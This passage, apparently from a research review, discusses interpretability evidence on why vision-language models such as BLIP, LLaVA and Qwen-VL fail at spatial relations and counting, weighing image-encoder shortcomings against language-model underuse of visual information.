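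Golovanevsky and colleagues found that one cross-attention head in a question-answering version of BLIP had large effects across all their tasks and linked the answer word to the matching part of the image. Another directed attention away from the object. In LLaVA-1.5, the heads that mattered for both text and image mostly reduced attention to a few uninformative image patches. The researchers conclude that BLIP's cross-attention heads ground words in images and LLaVA's self-attention heads do not.

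The causal part of this evidence is sound, but the conclusion about LLaVA is too strong. The researchers described what LLaVA's heads do by looking at how the position just before the answer attends to the image. If the words of the question have already collected the relevant information, as they do for spatial relations in Qwen3-VL, the link between word and object would be at a different position.

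They also showed that the choice of altered image affects the results. When they replaced the goat with random noise, patching in BLIP highlighted mainly the last layers and missed the middle layers found with the image pairs. MM-SHAP's black squares raise a similar concern.

*Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) reports patching experiments on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL in which finding an object and judging its relation to another seemed to depend on largely different heads. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the important heads for the two tasks were mostly different, though they were in about the same layers, 11 to 16. This may help explain why X-VLM, which learned to predict where objects are, gained so little on VALSE's spatial relations.

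### Evidence that the image encoder falls short

When a model chooses a foil, the image encoder may have failed to pass on the decisive detail, or the language model may have received it and not used it. Research on CLIP, which many generative models use as their image encoder, supports the first explanation. Some pairs of clearly different images have very similar CLIP vectors, and models that rely on CLIP often answer questions about them incorrectly.

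In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied spatial relations by changing the encoder's output directly. They showed models three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square to the left or right of the middle one. A simple classifier could read the order of the squares from the encoder's vectors, including those of the empty background above and below each square. Swapping only the vectors of the left and right squares did not reliably change the answer, but swapping the surrounding strips of background as well made the model name the colour of the square on the wrong side.

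The researchers then removed the information about order while keeping the colours. Accuracy fell substantially but stayed above chance, and further patching showed that the language model had computed its own ordering in its middle layers. The language model can therefore partly replace information that the encoder fails to supply. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in three models with CLIP encoders. When image vectors could take in less information from the rest of the image, the language model largely compensated for the loss.

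The most relevant result for failures comes from strengthening the signal. Cui and colleagues added the classifier's directions for position to all the image vectors of COCO photographs:

| Accuracy (%) | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2-VL 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 53 | 60 |
| Random directions added | 57 | 65 |
| Position directions added | 72 | 82 |

This corrected 40% of Gemma's errors and 54% of Qwen's. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the strength of the change separately for each item. However, random directions with strengths chosen the same way corrected only 10% and 13%, and the gains persisted when the researchers chose the strength using a separate set of items. Many errors on spatial relations therefore seem to come from a position signal that is too weak.

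*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) also traces the left-right distinction to the encoder. The experiments, on Qwen and InternVL models, altered the code that marks each patch's position for the encoder without changing what the patches show. The results suggest that this code shapes the directional information that the language model later uses in its answer, but the experiments did not test the whole path from code to answer. Mirroring the code also made Qwen2.5-VL worse at counting, so the edit affected more than left and right.

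### Evidence that the language model leaves information unused

In the opposite case, a model's internal vectors contain the answer but its output is wrong. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, marked a shape in one image and asked models which of four shapes in a second image matched it. When Qwen3-VL-2B could reason in writing first, it answered 97% correctly with familiar shapes such as stars and circles, but only 27% with random squiggles. It got 29% with squiggles when it answered directly, and both squiggle scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. Yet when the researchers picked the squiggle whose internal vector was most similar to that of the marked one, they were right 74% of the time.

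That comparison is easier than the model's own task, because the researchers supply the location of every shape. Two kinds of further training strengthen the case. When the researchers taught the model to call the squiggles by arbitrarily chosen names of ordinary objects, its accuracy on the matching task rose to 86%, although this training never involved comparing two images. With random strings of characters as names, it rose to 63%. After training directly on matching, the model scored 99% on new squiggles of the same complexity and between 63% and 99% on mazes, which it had never trained on. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that models tend to turn what they see into words and compare the words, which fails when they have no word for what they see.

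VALSE's foils name ordinary objects and actions, so few errors are likely to come from the model lacking a word. Counting is a closer test, because the model has words for all the numbers too. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, trained simple classifiers to read the number of shapes from the vectors at each layer. They concluded that the main fault is in the output layer, which turns the final vector into a word. Retraining only that layer raised accuracy by up to 21%.

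El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, reached a similar conclusion with four other models. Most of their classifiers recovered the true count for images with one to nine objects, often at an earlier layer than the one where the model's own answer was easiest to read. To test whether this information affects the output, they shifted the internal vector along the direction from the model's answer to the correct one. This raised accuracy, while shifts in random directions lowered it. The experiment shows that the direction can control the output, but because calculating it requires knowing the correct answer, it doesn't show that the model already had the right count when it made a mistake.

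The classifiers have a weakness too. Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counting Circuits* that on such simple pictures a classifier can exceed 99% before the language model has processed anything. It might succeed just because more shapes cover more of the page, a cue that would be of little use for counting objects in photographs.

They used patching instead, with pairs of images that show different numbers of black dots in the same layout. Up to about layer 15 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 28 layers, copying the image vectors from the first run into the second changed the second run's answer to the first image's count. Between layers 15 and 22, the effect moved to the last position before the answer. Copying the vectors for the question's words made almost no difference, so counting uses a more direct route than spatial relations do.

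*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that information for outlining objects builds up in the image vectors over the first two thirds of the language model and then drops steeply. This late drop need not cause errors if the transfer described above has already moved the relevant information to the answer position.

In a two-dimensional plot, Che and colleagues also found that the vectors for one to four dots formed separate groups, while those for larger numbers increasingly overlapped. Such plots can distort distances, but the pattern fits the behaviour of mPLUG-Owl3, which rejects small numbers for large groups and often fails to accept the exact number. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 8,000 pictures of dots and polygons and adjusting the heads involved in counting raised its accuracy on PixMo-Count photographs from 58.8% to 64.2%. Some of its errors therefore came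 from poor use of the encoder's output, but most errors remained.

### Telling the two causes apart on a foil

The evidence for the two explanations conflicts less than it appears to. A classifier can detect a very weak signal, so it may recover a cat's position from the encoder's vectors even if that position has too little influence on the answer. Either strengthening the signal or training the language model to respond to it could correct the same error, so success with one remedy doesn't rule out the other explanation.

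None of these experiments examined the errors models make on VALSE, and doing so is difficult because each VALSE item has only one image. For the cat that plays with a pocket knife on a table, a tester would need a second photograph with the cat underneath the table. If no classifier trained on the encoder's vectors for similar scenes could distinguish the two photographs, the vectors would probably lack information about the cat's position. If a classifier could distinguish them, but swapping the two photographs' vectors did not change the model's preference between "on" and "underneath", the language model would not be using that information. SVO-Probes and Winoground have image pairs that would allow this test for verbs and word order, respectively.
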